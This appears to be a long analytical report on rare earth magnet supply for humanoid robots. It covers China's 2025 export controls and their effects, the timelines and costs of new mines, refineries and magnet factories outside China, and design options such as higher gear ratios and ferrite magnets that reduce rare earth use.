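Accounts of this history disagree mainly about how much the Chinese state intended. Sanderson and the IEA both stress deliberate policy. Ifri (2019), a French foreign policy institute, lists Chinese policy as one of three main causes, along with environmental concern in the United States and Europe and freer world trade. On that view, the West's willingness to give up a dirty industry mattered at least as much as China's efforts to acquire it.

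Low prices are the hardest part to explain. Sanderson calls production quotas Beijing's main tool for managing prices, and argues that large quota increases in 2023 and 2024 held prices down and hurt foreign projects. NdPr oxide did fall from $124 a kilogram in 2022 to $55 in 2024. But 2022 was a peak year, and the mining quota grew by only about 6 per cent in 2024, so weak demand probably contributed to the fall too.

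The low prices that drove out rivals around 2000 look even less like a plan, because Beijing was trying at the time, with little success, to restrain its producers. Illegal mines, which paid no taxes and ignored environmental rules, supplied between a fifth and a third of Chinese output in the years before 2013, and local officials often protected them. In 1994, Chinese producers tried to fix prices to stop them falling. The state's role is much clearer in magnet making, where export quotas, taxes and refunds favoured factories in China for decades.

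China's tolerance of pollution probably matters less now than in the 1990s. If it were still the main advantage, China's shares of refining and magnet production should have fallen under the stricter rules after 2011, but Sanderson reports that both grew over the past decade. However, China avoided part of the cost of cleaning up by closing its own clay mines and buying from Myanmar.

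## What did China's 2025 export controls do to robot makers?

China's 2025 export controls disrupted magnet deliveries for about three months and affected at least one humanoid programme, Tesla's Optimus. They have also made dysprosium and terbium about five times as expensive in Europe as in China. There is little evidence that they slowed robot production after those first months, partly because Chinese companies build nearly all humanoids and can buy magnets at home without an export licence.

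### The 2010 cut-off

In 2010 China temporarily stopped rare earth shipments to Japan after a collision involving a Chinese fishing boat in disputed waters. Chinese officials denied ordering an embargo, and they published no rule for buyers to follow. In response, Japan financed other suppliers, mainly the Australian company Lynas. China still supplied about 76 per cent of Japan's rare earth imports in January 2026, according to figures Sanderson cites.

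The 2025 controls, by contrast, are based on written law. China's export control law took effect in December 2020, and detailed regulations for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, followed in December 2024. Sanderson argues that Beijing had this system ready before President Trump raised tariffs in 2025, and that the trade war was an opportunity to use it.

### Licences for seven elements

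On 4 April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued the rule, *Announcement No.18 of 2025*, on the day it took effect, so exporters had no time to apply in advance. It covers the metals, their oxides and compounds, many alloys, and three kinds of magnet: samarium-cobalt, NdFeB with dysprosium and NdFeB with terbium.

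Neodymium and praseodymium are not on the list, so a magnet factory outside China can buy refined Chinese NdPr without a licence. It does need a licence for dysprosium, which makes up less than 2 per cent of the weight of a typical robot magnet. The notice sets no minimum content, so even a trace of added dysprosium brings a finished magnet under the rule. Samarium-cobalt magnets are also controlled, but robot makers could use NdFeB grades without heavy rare earths.

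The notice lists magnets and magnetic powders but not motors or robots. Read literally, it lets a foreign company import complete Chinese actuators without a licence, and lets Unitree export finished humanoids. Like China's tax refunds on exported magnets, this gives manufacturers a reason to do more of the work in China.

### How a licence works

The Chinese supplier, not the foreign robot maker, applies for the licence. The application normally includes the sales contract, a technical description of the goods, and a statement of who will use them and for what. The ministry can take up to 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to review it. When the goods reach customs, the supplier must declare whether they are on the control list, and officers hold the shipment while they resolve any doubts. This could also delay magnets that need no licence, because nobody can see whether a magnet contains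 dysprosium.

The end-use statement is harder to write for a humanoid than for a washing machine, because a humanoid is a general-purpose machine and its maker may not know who will buy it or what they will do with it. China has also banned exports of all dual-use goods to American military users since December 2024, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A company that sells robots to both warehouses and armed forces could therefore have trouble getting magnets even for the warehouse robots.

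### Tesla and the carmakers

On 22 April 2025, 18 days after the notice, Elon Musk said the controls had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robots (Reuters, *Musk says Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots affected by China's export curbs*, 2025). He told investors on the same call that the problem was the permanent magnets in the arm actuators (Adamas Intelligence, 2025). Tesla was working with China to get a licence. Chinese officials wanted assurances that the magnets had no military use, and Musk said, "They're just going into a humanoid robot," according to Fortune.

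Musk's remarks show that the controls caused a problem, but he didn't say how many robots Tesla had been unable to build. There seems to be no public record of when, or whether, the licence arrived. Yang Jie, an export control lawyer in Shanghai quoted in the same article, expected licences for shipments to the United States to take at least six months. That was too pessimistic for magnets as a whole. Shipments to the United States fell sharply in April, May and June, but Sanderson finds that they were back at their 2024 average by July.

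Carmakers lost more production than robot makers because they use far more magnets. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids used more than 800 times as much magnet material as humanoids in 2025. Some carmakers cut output or stopped production lines that spring, and in June the European association of car suppliers reported "significant disruption". Carmakers also had finished products and thousands of waiting customers, while most humanoid programmes outside China were still building prototypes and small batches.

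### The October rules

China went much further on 9 October 2025, when it issued six notices. As Pillsbury summarises them, they covered:

- five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium) and magnets containing them
- equipment for producing and processing rare earths
- rare earth technology, including help from Chinese citizens and companies for magnet production abroad
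- materials and equipment for lithium batteries and graphite anodes
- synthetic diamond and other very hard materials
- certain goods made outside China with Chinese rare earths or Chinese technology

Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. This was the first time China had tried to control trade between other countries in this way. The products included magnets with dysprosium or terbium, and parts and modules containing those magnets. The 0.1 per cent rule applied to the seven elements China had controlled since April, but not to the five it added in October.

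Suppose a Japanese factory makes a magnet with Chinese dysprosium, a Vietnamese factory builds it into an actuator, and an American company fits the actuator to a robot. The Japanese and Vietnamese companies could each need a Chinese licence to export their product. They would also have to tell the buyer in writing how much controlled Chinese material the product contained. In principle, China would refuse licences for military users and for companies at least half owned by a business on its control or watch lists.

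A rough calculation shows how many robot parts the threshold could catch. If a humanoid's 57 g of heavy rare earth is all dysprosium and is spread over 28 joints, as in the body of Optimus, each joint contains about 2 g, equivalent to 2.3 g of oxide:

Value of the dysprosium: 2.3 g × $239 per kg = $0.55

Highest actuator value that needs a licence: $0.55 / 0.001 = $550

At five times that dysprosium price, actuators worth up to about $2,750 would need a licence. A shortage would bring more products under the rule because the threshold depends on the metal's value, not its weight.

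The 0.1 per cent rule did not take effect on 1 December 2025 as planned. On 7 November, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China suspended all six notices until 10 November 2026. The United States in turn suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by businesses on its blacklist.

### What is still in force?

The suspension left the April licensing requirement in place. A White House fact sheet said that China would issue general licences for American users of rare earths, which could have spared them a separate application for each shipment. China's announcements soon after the meeting did not mention general licences.

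A third set of restrictions covers gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials. In December 2024 China said it would in principle not license their sale to the United States. It suspended that policy on 9 November 2025, along with stricter checks on graphite, but kept the ban on dual-use exports to the American military. The policy matters little for robots, which need only grams of gallium.

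American expectations had fallen by the time Trump and Xi met again in May 2026. In October 2025 Washington had said that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* notes that the White House dropped this wording after the May meeting and said only that Beijing would address concerns about shortages. The White House included neodymium among the metals it named, although neodymium needs no licence. It may have done so because American buyers were short of finished magnets and referred to them by their main rare earth.

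On 9 November 2026, one day before the October rules were due to return, China extended their suspension to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The extension covers all six notices but not the April licences (Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen ten days later but reached no new agreement on rare earths (EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026)). On 24 November China also extended its suspension of restrictions on gallium and the other materials to 27 January (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)).

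| Measure | What it covers | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 licences | Seven rare earths; samarium-cobalt magnets; NdFeB magnets with dysprosium or terbium | In force |
| October 2025 rules | Five more rare earths; equipment and technology; battery materials; foreign goods with 0.1% Chinese content | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| December 2024 policy towards the United States | Gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |

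The April licence requirements are likely to outlast the trade talks. Sanderson expects China to keep them whatever it concedes to Washington, because they give it lasting influence over foreign industries. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that they were still in force on 1 December.

### A separate dispute with Japan

Japan faces tighter restrictions than most countries because of a dispute over Taiwan. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had said Japan would help defend the island if it came under attack. In January 2026 China responded by banning exports of dual-use goods, including the controlled rare earths, to Japan's military and to any other user who could strengthen Japan's military capabilities.

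A month later China banned dual-use exports to 20 Japanese companies and organisations and put another 20 on a watch list. The banned companies include the aerospace business of Kawasaki Heavy Industries, which also makes factory robots. The watch list includes TDK, one of the world's largest makers of rare earth magnets. A robot maker that buys Japanese motors or magnets to avoid Chinese suppliers could still be hurt by Chinese controls if its Japanese supplier can't get dysprosium.

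### What happened to exports?

China's magnet exports fell sharply in April and May 2025, but Sanderson finds that they ended the year higher than in 2024. Hsiao's *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (2026) reports that they then reached a record in the first half of 2026. The United States and Japan did much worse than other buyers. Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) puts shipments to the United States in 2026, up to July's customs figures, at 20 per cent below their 2022–2024 average.

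The figures for August 2026 come from MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) and China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). The American figures for August 2025 and July 2026 are calculated from MiningMX's percentage changes.

| Month | Magnets to the United States | Magnets to Japan |
|---|---|---|
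| August 2025 | about 590 t | nearly 256 t |
| July 2026 | about 640 t | 52.2% less than in July 2025 |
| August 2026 | 512 t | about 212 t |

Monthly figures vary a lot, so the fall of a fifth in shipments to the United States between July and August is weak evidence on its own. The longer comparison with 2022–2024 is better evidence, but it can't isolate the effect of licensing, because tariffs and new American magnet factories may also have reduced purchases from China.

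Trade in all rare earth products shows a similar split between countries. In June 2026, Chinese exports to the United States fell 49 per cent from a year earlier and those to Japan fell 43.8 per cent, but those to the Netherlands rose 121.4 per cent (China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026)). Some of the Dutch imports probably went on to other European countries. China's Ministry of Commerce has since offered to keep helping European applicants with licences, but wants Europe to help Chinese companies with licences for dual-use goods in return (Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026)).

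Magnet factories outside China lost more of their supply than buyers of finished magnets did. Chinese exports of dysprosium oxide fell to zero in May 2025, and exports of terbium oxide collapsed too. Total rare earth exports still rose by 12.9 per cent in 2025 to a record 62,585 t, but that total includes cheap metals such as lanthanum and cerium, so it can rise even when dysprosium exports fall by a few tonnes. In the first ten months of 2026 the total fell by 8.7 per cent by volume, according to ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026).

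China may have restricted these metals partly because it was short of them. It introduced the licences a month after the conflict in Myanmar had cut its imports of heavy rare earths, and Sanderson suggests that Beijing wanted to stop unnecessary exports. That would explain why China left out NdPr, which it mines in large amounts. It explains the timing less well, because the notice also came just after Trump announced new tariffs. China could have wanted both to conserve the metals and to respond to the tariffs, and controls that conserve the metals would remain useful to it even after a trade deal.

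### What did it cost?

The IEA reported in 2026 that dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. If the 2025 price of $239 a kilogram for dysprosium oxide is close to the Chinese price, the difference for a humanoid with 57 g of dysprosium, or 65 g of oxide, is:

In China: 65 g × $239 per kg = about $16

In Europe: 65 g × $1,195 per kg = about $78

The extra $62 is about 0.3 per cent of the $20,000 that Nikolic assumes for a whole robot, which is too little to make any robot maker stop production.

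The price difference matters much more to a magnet maker. Each kilogram of robot magnet needs about 20 g of dysprosium oxide, which would cost about $24 at the European price instead of $5. The NdPr oxide in the same magnet cost about $24 in 2025. A European magnet factory that pays five times as much for dysprosium as a Chinese one will struggle to compete, even for customers who would like a second supplier.

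The IEA also estimates that full enforcement of the suspended October rules could put at risk $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China in the car, high-tech, defence and energy industries. This figure is the value of the production at risk, not a forecast of losses, and is sometimes misread as the damage from the April licences. It is so large because a car cannot be finished without its magnets, even though rare earths make up less than 1 per cent of its value.

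### Delay, cost or lost production?

Robot makers outside China made too few robots in 2025 and 2026 for the controls to hold back many. By Zhang Feng's count, they shipped about 1,200 humanoids in the first half of 2026. At 3.25 kg of magnets per robot, those humanoids needed about 4 t. In August 2026 alone, China sent the United States 512 t of magnets, enough for about 158,000 humanoids.

A robot maker can't simply use magnets made to a carmaker's shape and grade. A shortage of a few kilograms can stop work on an actuator if no other magnet fits it. Musk's complaint about Optimus's arm is consistent with this kind of shortage. A company can protect itself by stocking several months' supply of magnets, which is cheap for a small programme but difficult if engineers keep changing the motors, as they often do before mass production.

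Sanderson's interviews also suggest that delay was the main problem, as British companies reported more trouble from late deliveries in 2025 than from a complete loss of supply. The sample was small and not representative, and it covered rare earth and defence companies rather than robot makers. Still, the companies' accounts fit the customs data, in which magnet exports recovered within a few months.

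The controls may have helped Chinese robot makers, who could buy the same magnets without a licence or an end-use statement. However, a few months of delay in 2025 cannot explain a lead as large as theirs. They also have cheaper parts, more suppliers nearby and strong demand at home. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many robots foreign companies would have built without the controls, and the effect would be hard to detect because so few of those robots are in production.

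Licences could limit production much more if foreign companies start building robots in large numbers. The 3.15 million humanoids that Goldman Sachs expects from makers outside China in 2035 would need about 10,200 t of magnets, or 850 t a month, more than China now sends to the United States for all purposes. Stockpiling would be expensive at that scale, and a three-month delay like the one in 2025 could hold up nearly 800,000 robots.

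## How fast can new mines, refineries and magnet factories be built?

Outside China, a new rare earth mine takes about eight years on average, and the two largest refineries each needed most of a decade to approach full output. Companies can build a magnet factory in two to four years, but customers then have to approve its magnets. World supply has roughly doubled in ten years, and if it kept growing at that pace, it would cover most forecasts of robot production up to 2035. Making 100 million robots a year would require supply to grow faster, and companies would have to start the new mines long before the orders arrived.

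### How fast supply has grown

Demand for the four magnet rare earths has doubled since 2015, according to the IEA. That is growth of about 7 per cent a year. Supply stayed ahead of demand, even though annual electric car sales rose from 300,000 to more than 17 million over roughly the same decade.

China's rare earth industry has grown much faster than 7 per cent a year for short periods. The country's mining quota rose from 140,000 t of rare earth oxide in 2020 to 255,000 t in 2023, an average of 22 per cent a year, although part of the increase may have legalised mining that was already happening. According to Chinese industry figures, output of sintered NdFeB magnets grew by about 16 per cent in 2021, to some 207,000 t. Rougher estimates for the early 2000s put magnet growth at around 30 per cent a year, from a base of only several thousand tonnes.

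At 7 per cent a year, NdPr supply would grow from 87,000 t in 2024 to about 183,000 t in 2035. S&P Global expects buyers to want about 150,000 t that year (174,000 t of oxide), so supply would be ample. But mining companies try not to produce more than they can sell. If supply only matches that demand in 2035, the 100 million humanoids a year in Nikolic's scenario for 2040 would add 92,000 t in five years, even if no other use grew:

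Growth needed: (242,000 / 150,000)^(1/5) = 1.10, or 10 per cent a year

That rate is faster than the world has managed over the past decade and less than half the rate at which China's quotas grew from 2020 to 2023. Starting the mines early enough would be harder than reaching that rate. A mine that opens in 2040 has to begin development by about 2032. If sales follow Goldman Sachs's forecasts, robot makers would be selling only about two million humanoids a year by then, so investors would have to pay for the mine based on a forecast of later demand.

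### How long recent projects have taken

The dates below come mostly from company announcements. The starting points differ, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

| Project | Start | First output | Progress since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynas refinery, Malaysia | Approved in 2008 | Early 2013 | About 80% of planned output in 2018 |
| Mountain Pass mine and refinery, US | Mine restarted in 2018 | Separated NdPr in 2023 | About two thirds of planned NdPr output in late 2026 |
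| Serra Verde clay mine, Brazil | Exploration from around 2009 | 2024 | Still expanding |
| Eneabba refinery, Australia | State loan in 2022 | None yet | 65% built in October 2026 |
| Narva magnet factory, Estonia | Ground broken in 2023 | 2025 | Still expanding |
| Independence magnet factory, US | Announced in 2021 | First magnets on commercial equipment by early 2026 | First sales due at the end of 2026 |

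A company starting from nothing will probably take longer than Mountain Pass or Narva did, because both projects built on existing operations. MP Materials, the current owner of Mountain Pass, took over an existing mine and a partly working refinery. Molycorp, a previous owner, had begun rebuilding the site in 2011 and went bankrupt in 2015, before the refinery reached its planned output. Narva's owner, Neo Performance Materials, already ran a rare earth refinery nearby in Estonia.

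### Why mines take longest

Most of the eight years pass before a mine produces anything. The company has to map the deposit, test how to process the ore, obtain environmental permits and negotiate with local people. It can make a final decision to build only after these steps, and by then it usually needs customers who have agreed to buy the output. The IEA describes a deadlock at this stage, in which lenders want orders and customers want proof that the product works before ordering.

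Small mining companies own many of the projects and can't fund them on their own. Their income is also hard to predict, because monthly rare earth prices over the past decade have been about twice as volatile as those of natural gas and three times as volatile as those of crude oil.

Clay mines are cheaper than hard-rock mines, which the IEA finds need nearly twice as much capital per tonne and cost three times as much to run. But clay often has lower grades than hard rock, and miners recover less of the rare earths in it. Serra Verde, the Brazilian clay mine, aims to extract 6,400 t of rare earth oxide a year by the end of 2027, according to Alden.

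High prices do little to speed up existing mines and refineries in the short run. International Business Times' *Lynas Shares Reverse Early Slide to Close Up 4%* (2026) reports that record prices raised the Australian company Lynas's quarterly revenue by 55 per cent while its sales volumes fell by 17.7 per cent, though one quarter's sales can fall for many reasons.

### Why refineries start slowly

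Permits can delay a refinery as much as they delay a mine, because refinery waste is often radioactive. In Malaysia, protests and court cases over the waste held up Lynas's operating licence until September 2012, when the first part of the plant was already largely built. Construction also takes years. The Australian government lent Iluka Resources A$1.25 billion for the Eneabba refinery in 2022 and later raised the loan to A$1.65 billion. In October 2026 the refinery was 65 per cent complete, according to International Business Times' *Iluka Shares Rise 8% as Mineral Sands Miner Hits Rare Earths Milestones* (2026).

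Operators then have to tune the plant. The separation tanks are linked, so a disturbance in one spreads to the others. Michael Rosenthal, MP Materials' chief operating officer, told investors in November that the effects of minor disruptions can last several weeks (Griffin, 2026, *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). Each ore also needs its own settings, which slows companies that lack China's data.

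MP's output shows how long the tuning takes. The company made its first separated NdPr in 2023. MP Materials (2026) reported 2,599 t of NdPr oxide for 2025, twice as much as in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 the company made 1,018 t, an annual rate of about 4,100 t, compared with its long-standing plan for about 6,000 t. For parts of that quarter the refinery ran at more than 450 t a month, or 5,400 t a year, so the equipment can run close to the planned rate but has not yet done so for long.

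Heavy rare earths are harder to separate than light ones, and the IEA says the process can take up to 40 times as many stages. MP, which has started its first heavy rare earth circuits, expected to begin commercial-scale production of dysprosium and terbium by the end of 2026, mainly for its own magnets. Lynas is expanding its heavy rare earth plant in Malaysia but says the project has gone over budget (Gao, 2026). David Merriman of the consultancy Project Blue said buyers outside China would face bottlenecks in heavy rare earths throughout 2026 and 2027 while companies finish new plants (Keen and Georges, 2026).

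### Machines, skills and approval for magnets

A magnet factory needs less land and fewer permits than a mine, but it needs machines that few companies outside China make. The IEA estimates that equipment for making metal, alloy and magnets costs 5 to 12 times as much from suppliers outside China and often takes two to three times as long to arrive. Non-Chinese presses for aligning the powder in a magnetic field cost about ten times as much as Chinese ones and are less advanced. Only one company outside China sells equipment for grain-boundary diffusion, the process that saves dysprosium, and it charges about 12 times the Chinese price. Patents on the process have led to lawsuits.

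These prices and delays could fall as more factories place orders. Many of the suppliers build machines for other industries and adapt them for rare earths one at a time, so steady orders would let them standardise. Skills may take longer to develop. Sintering depends on know-how that workers gain by trial and error, and cutting magnets precisely at high speed takes practice even with the right machines.

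The last step is qualification, in which a customer tests the magnets and approves them for a particular part. MP announced the Independence factory in Texas in 2021, with General Motors as its first customer. MP completed qualification in 2026 and planned to ship the factory's first magnets for sale in the last quarter. Ryan Corbett, MP's chief financial officer, expects sales to stay small and uneven until the second half of 2027, because customers will first use up the magnets they have and then switch to MP's one car programme or plant at a time. On that schedule, substantial sales will begin almost six years after the factory was announced.

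Robot makers might approve magnets faster than carmakers, who have to meet strict safety standards. But robot makers change their motors more often, and a new magnet shape can require another round of tests.

### Supply and demand outside China

The IEA expects demand for magnet rare earths outside China to grow by about half, from 40,000 t today to around 60,000 t in 2035. Its estimates below show how much of that demand could be met by plants outside China and Myanmar.

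| Stage | Demand covered today | 2035 demand covered by existing plants and their planned expansions | Increase needed to cover all 2035 demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 45% | about 50% | 2 times |
| Refining | 20% | about 25% | 4 times |
| Magnets | 14% | well below 20% | 6 times |

New projects could narrow these gaps. If companies completed everything they had announced by early 2026, mines outside China would produce more than 50,000 t of magnet rare earths in 2035, and refineries just under 40,000 t. Magnet factories there would use only 18,000 t, to make about 57,000 t of magnets. That would be enough for 17.5 million humanoids, but only if cars, wind turbines and every other product got none. Much of the metal from the new mines would still have to go to China to be made into magnets.

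Alden's figures for NdPr also show that refining is a tighter limit than mining. Mines outside China and Myanmar produce about 16,000 t a year, enough for 17.8 million robots, while the 7,800 t refined outside China is enough for only 8.7 million. The refining figure is based on company reports for 2025. MP's growth since then adds the equivalent of about 1,300 t of metal a year, which would make the total enough for around 10 million robots. If other buyers outside China take nine tenths of the metal, the rest is enough for one million robots.

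Smith (2026), in *Lynas expands global footprint, eyes new rare earths supply deals*, reports that Lynas is negotiating for ore from other companies' mines and plans a magnet plant in the United States.

### What would it cost?

The IEA estimates that meeting all demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years: $30 billion for refining, $21 billion for magnets and the remaining $9 billion or so for mining. Copper, nickel, lithium and cobalt together need about $800 billion by 2035.

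The IEA's capital costs also give a rough price for supplying robots. A tonne of yearly capacity costs about $100,000 at a mine and $200,000 at a refinery, counting all the rare earths together. The 0.92 kg of NdPr in a humanoid equals 1.07 kg of oxide. If NdPr makes up a fifth of the rare earths in the ore:

Total rare earth oxide per robot: 1.07 kg / 0.2 = 5.35 kg

Capital for one robot a year: 5.35 kg × $300 per kg = about $1,600

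Capacity for 10 million robots a year would therefore cost about $16 billion, not counting magnet factories. At Nikolic's price of $20,000 each, those robots would bring in $200 billion a year. If the mines and refineries operated for 20 years, they would add about $80, plus interest, to the cost of each robot. Robot makers could easily afford that, but the investors who build the mines carry the risk that the robots never sell or that Chinese suppliers undercut them.

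Chinese competition is a serious risk because new plants elsewhere cost more to build and run. In July 2026 the IEA estimated that, for critical minerals in general, capital costs for refining projects are 20 to more than 150 per cent higher outside the dominant supplier country, and operating costs are about 50 per cent higher on average. The gap is much wider for some rare earth steps, such as breaking down and leaching the ore, which costs 2.5 to 10 times as much outside China.

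### Price floors, loans and the 2027 ban

The United States has gone furthest in taking on that risk. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, which together with warrants could give it about 15 per cent of the company. It also guaranteed MP at least $110 a kilogram for NdPr for ten years, with the government paying the difference when the market price is lower. MP Materials (2025) says the guarantee began on 1 October 2025.

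The payments have shrunk as prices have risen. MP Materials (2026) reported $42.3 million of price support for the first quarter of 2026, or about $42 for each kilogram of NdPr sold. For the last quarter, MP expected a market price of about $100 per kilogram and support of about $8. The guarantee costs the government little while metal is scarce and would protect MP if a glut pushed prices down again.

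The agreement also supports 10X, a second MP magnet factory in Texas. Together with Independence, it should give the company capacity for 10,000 t of magnets a year, according to *MP Materials Q3 2025 slides* (2025). That would be enough for about 3.1 million humanoids, almost exactly the number Goldman Sachs expects from makers outside China in 2035. But 10X won't start until late 2028, and MP's chief executive, Jim Litinsky, says customers have already contracted for all of the factory's planned output.

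Vulcan Elements, which is building a magnet factory in North Carolina, has a $620 million Pentagon loan and $50 million in Commerce Department incentives. USA Rare Earth has announced a letter of intent for a $1.3 billion loan and $277 million in other funding, to cover everything from developing its Texas deposit to making magnets. Advanced economies committed about $65 billion of public money to critical minerals of all kinds in 2025, but the IEA finds that governments have paid out considerably less.

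The US military will soon provide a protected market too. US law already keeps magnets made in China out of most military equipment, and from 1 January 2027 the ban will extend to magnets containing rare earths mined or refined there. The ban doesn't apply to robots for warehouses or homes. It gives new factories customers who can't switch back to cheaper Chinese magnets, but in the short term it also increases competition for the small amount of rare earth metal produced outside China.

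### Could there be too many magnet factories?

IDTechEx predicts that companies will build far more magnet factories than the world needs. Gibson (2026) reports in *Rare earth magnet race risks global oversupply* that the firm expects demand to reach about 1.5 times today's level in ten years. Capacity would grow much faster, so factories would run at only 59 per cent of capacity in 2037. The firm expects American output to rise more than twentyfold, but China would still have 75 per cent of world capacity. One Chinese company, Giastar, is building a factory with a capacity of 100,000 t a year, enough for 31 million humanoids. That is almost twice the 57,000 t the IEA counts in all the plans outside China.

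This forecast and the IEA's warning of a shortage can both be right, because IDTechEx compares capacity with demand for the whole world, while the IEA compares them only outside China. A surplus in China doesn't help an American robot maker if the Chinese government withholds export licences.

A surplus could make a later shortage worse. While China allows exports, its spare magnets would push prices down, and factories elsewhere without a price floor or military customers could close. If China then restricted exports again, foreign robot makers would have fewer suppliers. The IEA warns that the rare earth market is so small that a few new producers could cause oversupply, which makes lenders cautious.

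If IDTechEx's forecasts of demand and capacity are right, the magnet factories idle in 2037 could make about 320,000 t more magnets, enough for nearly 100 million humanoids. If they had the composition Alden assumes for robot magnets, these would need about 90,000 t of extra NdPr, slightly more than the world bought in 2024. Robot makers could therefore use the spare factories only if mines and refineries, which take longest to build, had expanded too.

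## Can robots be built with fewer rare earths or none?

Higher gear ratios could more than halve the magnet material in some humanoids, and ferrite magnets in the larger joints could replace about nine tenths of it. But higher gear ratios make joints stiffer, and ferrite magnets make them heavier. Nobody appears to have published test results for a humanoid whose joint motors contain no rare earths. The best measurements of motors without rare earths come from car motors, which do a different job.

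The IEA lists three ways to save rare earths: using less heavy rare earth in existing magnets, replacing one heavy rare earth with a more available one, and developing technology that needs little or no rare earth. Swapping dysprosium for terbium, or the reverse, would help robot makers little, because both come from the same clays and China requires export licences for both.

### Less dysprosium in the same magnets

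Grain-boundary diffusion puts dysprosium only at the edges of a magnet's crystals, which cuts the amount needed by half or more but doesn't save any NdPr. The dysprosium seeps only a few millimetres into the surface, so the process suits the thin magnets in robot joints. The estimate of 57 g per humanoid, based on Alden's figures, already includes the dysprosium saving.

Magnets with smaller grains can work without heavy rare earths. In 2016 Honda and the steelmaker Daido introduced such magnets in the drive motor of a hybrid car. Daido pressed the hot alloy into shape instead of sintering it, which kept the grains to about a tenth of the usual size.

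Robot makers can also buy ordinary H-grade magnets made without heavy rare earths, but these magnets have about a fifth less remanence than the strongest SH grade. To get the same torque, the designer has to make the rotor about a quarter longer, and the robot then needs about a third more NdPr. A manufacturer outside China might accept that, since NdPr needs no export licence.

### How gearing saves magnets

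Two relationships govern the choice of gear ratio:

Joint torque ≈ gear ratio × motor torque

Inertia felt at the joint = (gear ratio)² × rotor inertia

The square in the second line comes from the rotor's kinetic energy. If the joint turns at speed ω, a rotor with inertia J behind a gear ratio of N turns at Nω. Its energy is ½J(Nω)², or ½(N²J)ω². Anything that pushes the limb has to supply that energy, so at the joint the rotor acts as if its inertia were N²J.

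Doubling the gear ratio halves the torque the motor has to supply. If the designer halves the rotor's length in response, the magnet mass and the rotor's inertia both halve. The inertia felt at the joint still doubles (4 × ½), because it rises with the square of the gear ratio. If the designer instead shrinks every dimension by about a fifth, the magnet mass still halves, but the rotor's inertia falls to 0.31 of its original value because it varies with the fifth power of size. The inertia felt at the joint then rises by only 26 per cent. Real motors do somewhat worse, because a small stator has less room for copper.

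A narrow, highly geared motor can have less inertia, as felt at the joint, than a wide motor with little gearing. *AGILOped* compares its 36:1 actuator with a flat 7:1 model that has the same peak torque, about 40 Nm. The flat model weighs 1.1 kg, twice as much as the 36:1 actuator, and has more inertia. The 36:1 actuator is also fast enough for most purposes, as it exceeds 10 radians per second, about the peak joint speed of a person sprinting at 6 metres per second.

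Friction in the gearbox is often the bigger problem. The review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) explains that a highly geared joint can become impossible to turn from the outside. The gear teeth then take much of the shock when the robot's foot hits the ground. The controller also can't calculate the joint's torque from the motor current, because friction absorbs an unknown share of the motor's torque. Designers can put a spring between the gearbox and the limb to soften the impact, and measure its stretch to find the torque, but this adds parts and slows the joint's response.

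Most robots with high gear ratios use harmonic drives, in which an oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible cup and presses the teeth on the cup's outside against a rigid toothed ring. The ring has two more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth. A cup with 200 teeth therefore gives a gear ratio of 100.

| | Harmonic drive | Quasi-direct drive |
|---|---|---|
| Typical gear ratio | 50–160 | 6–10 |
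| Motor torque for a 100 Nm joint, ignoring friction | 0.6–2 Nm | 10–17 Nm |
| Response to a push or a hard landing | Stiff | Gives way |
| How the controller finds the joint torque | Extra sensor or spring | Motor current |
| Magnet in a humanoid, according to Alden | Towards 2 kg | Towards 4.5 kg |

Cutting a robot's magnets from 4.5 to 2 kg would save about 0.7 kg of NdPr and 44 g of dysprosium. Gearing alone would probably save less, because the robots in the two estimates may also differ in size and number of joints.

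Alden finds that Western humanoids tend to use harmonic drives and Chinese ones quasi-direct drives. Chinese companies can buy magnets cheaply, so a bigger motor costs them less than a precision gearbox. If magnets became scarce in China too, its robot makers could save a lot of metal by switching to gearboxes already on sale, though they would have to redesign the robots' legs and the software that controls them.

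Designers already choose gear ratios joint by joint, mostly for reasons other than saving magnets. The knee motor of the entertainment humanoid in *From Screen to Stage* (2025) would have overheated, so the designers added a 3:1 gearbox. With the same motor, the gearbox cuts the torque the motor must supply to a third and the heat in its coils to about a ninth, but multiplies the motor inertia felt at the joint by nine. *The Duke Humanoid* (2024) describes a robot that uses the same motor in every joint but varies the gear ratio. Identical motors are easy to swap, but those in lightly loaded joints contain more magnet than they need.

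### Ferrite in the large joints

Ferrite contains iron, oxygen, and barium or strontium, all plentiful. It also withstands heat well. Granados-Miralles and Jenuš report that its coercivity rises with temperature, up to about 250 °C for barium ferrite, while NdFeB's falls. A ferrite motor is therefore easiest to demagnetise when it is cold.

Ferrite magnets are much weaker than NdFeB magnets. Matching the field of 3 kg of NdFeB would take about ten times the volume, or about 4 litres of ferrite weighing 20 kg, which is far too much for a humanoid.

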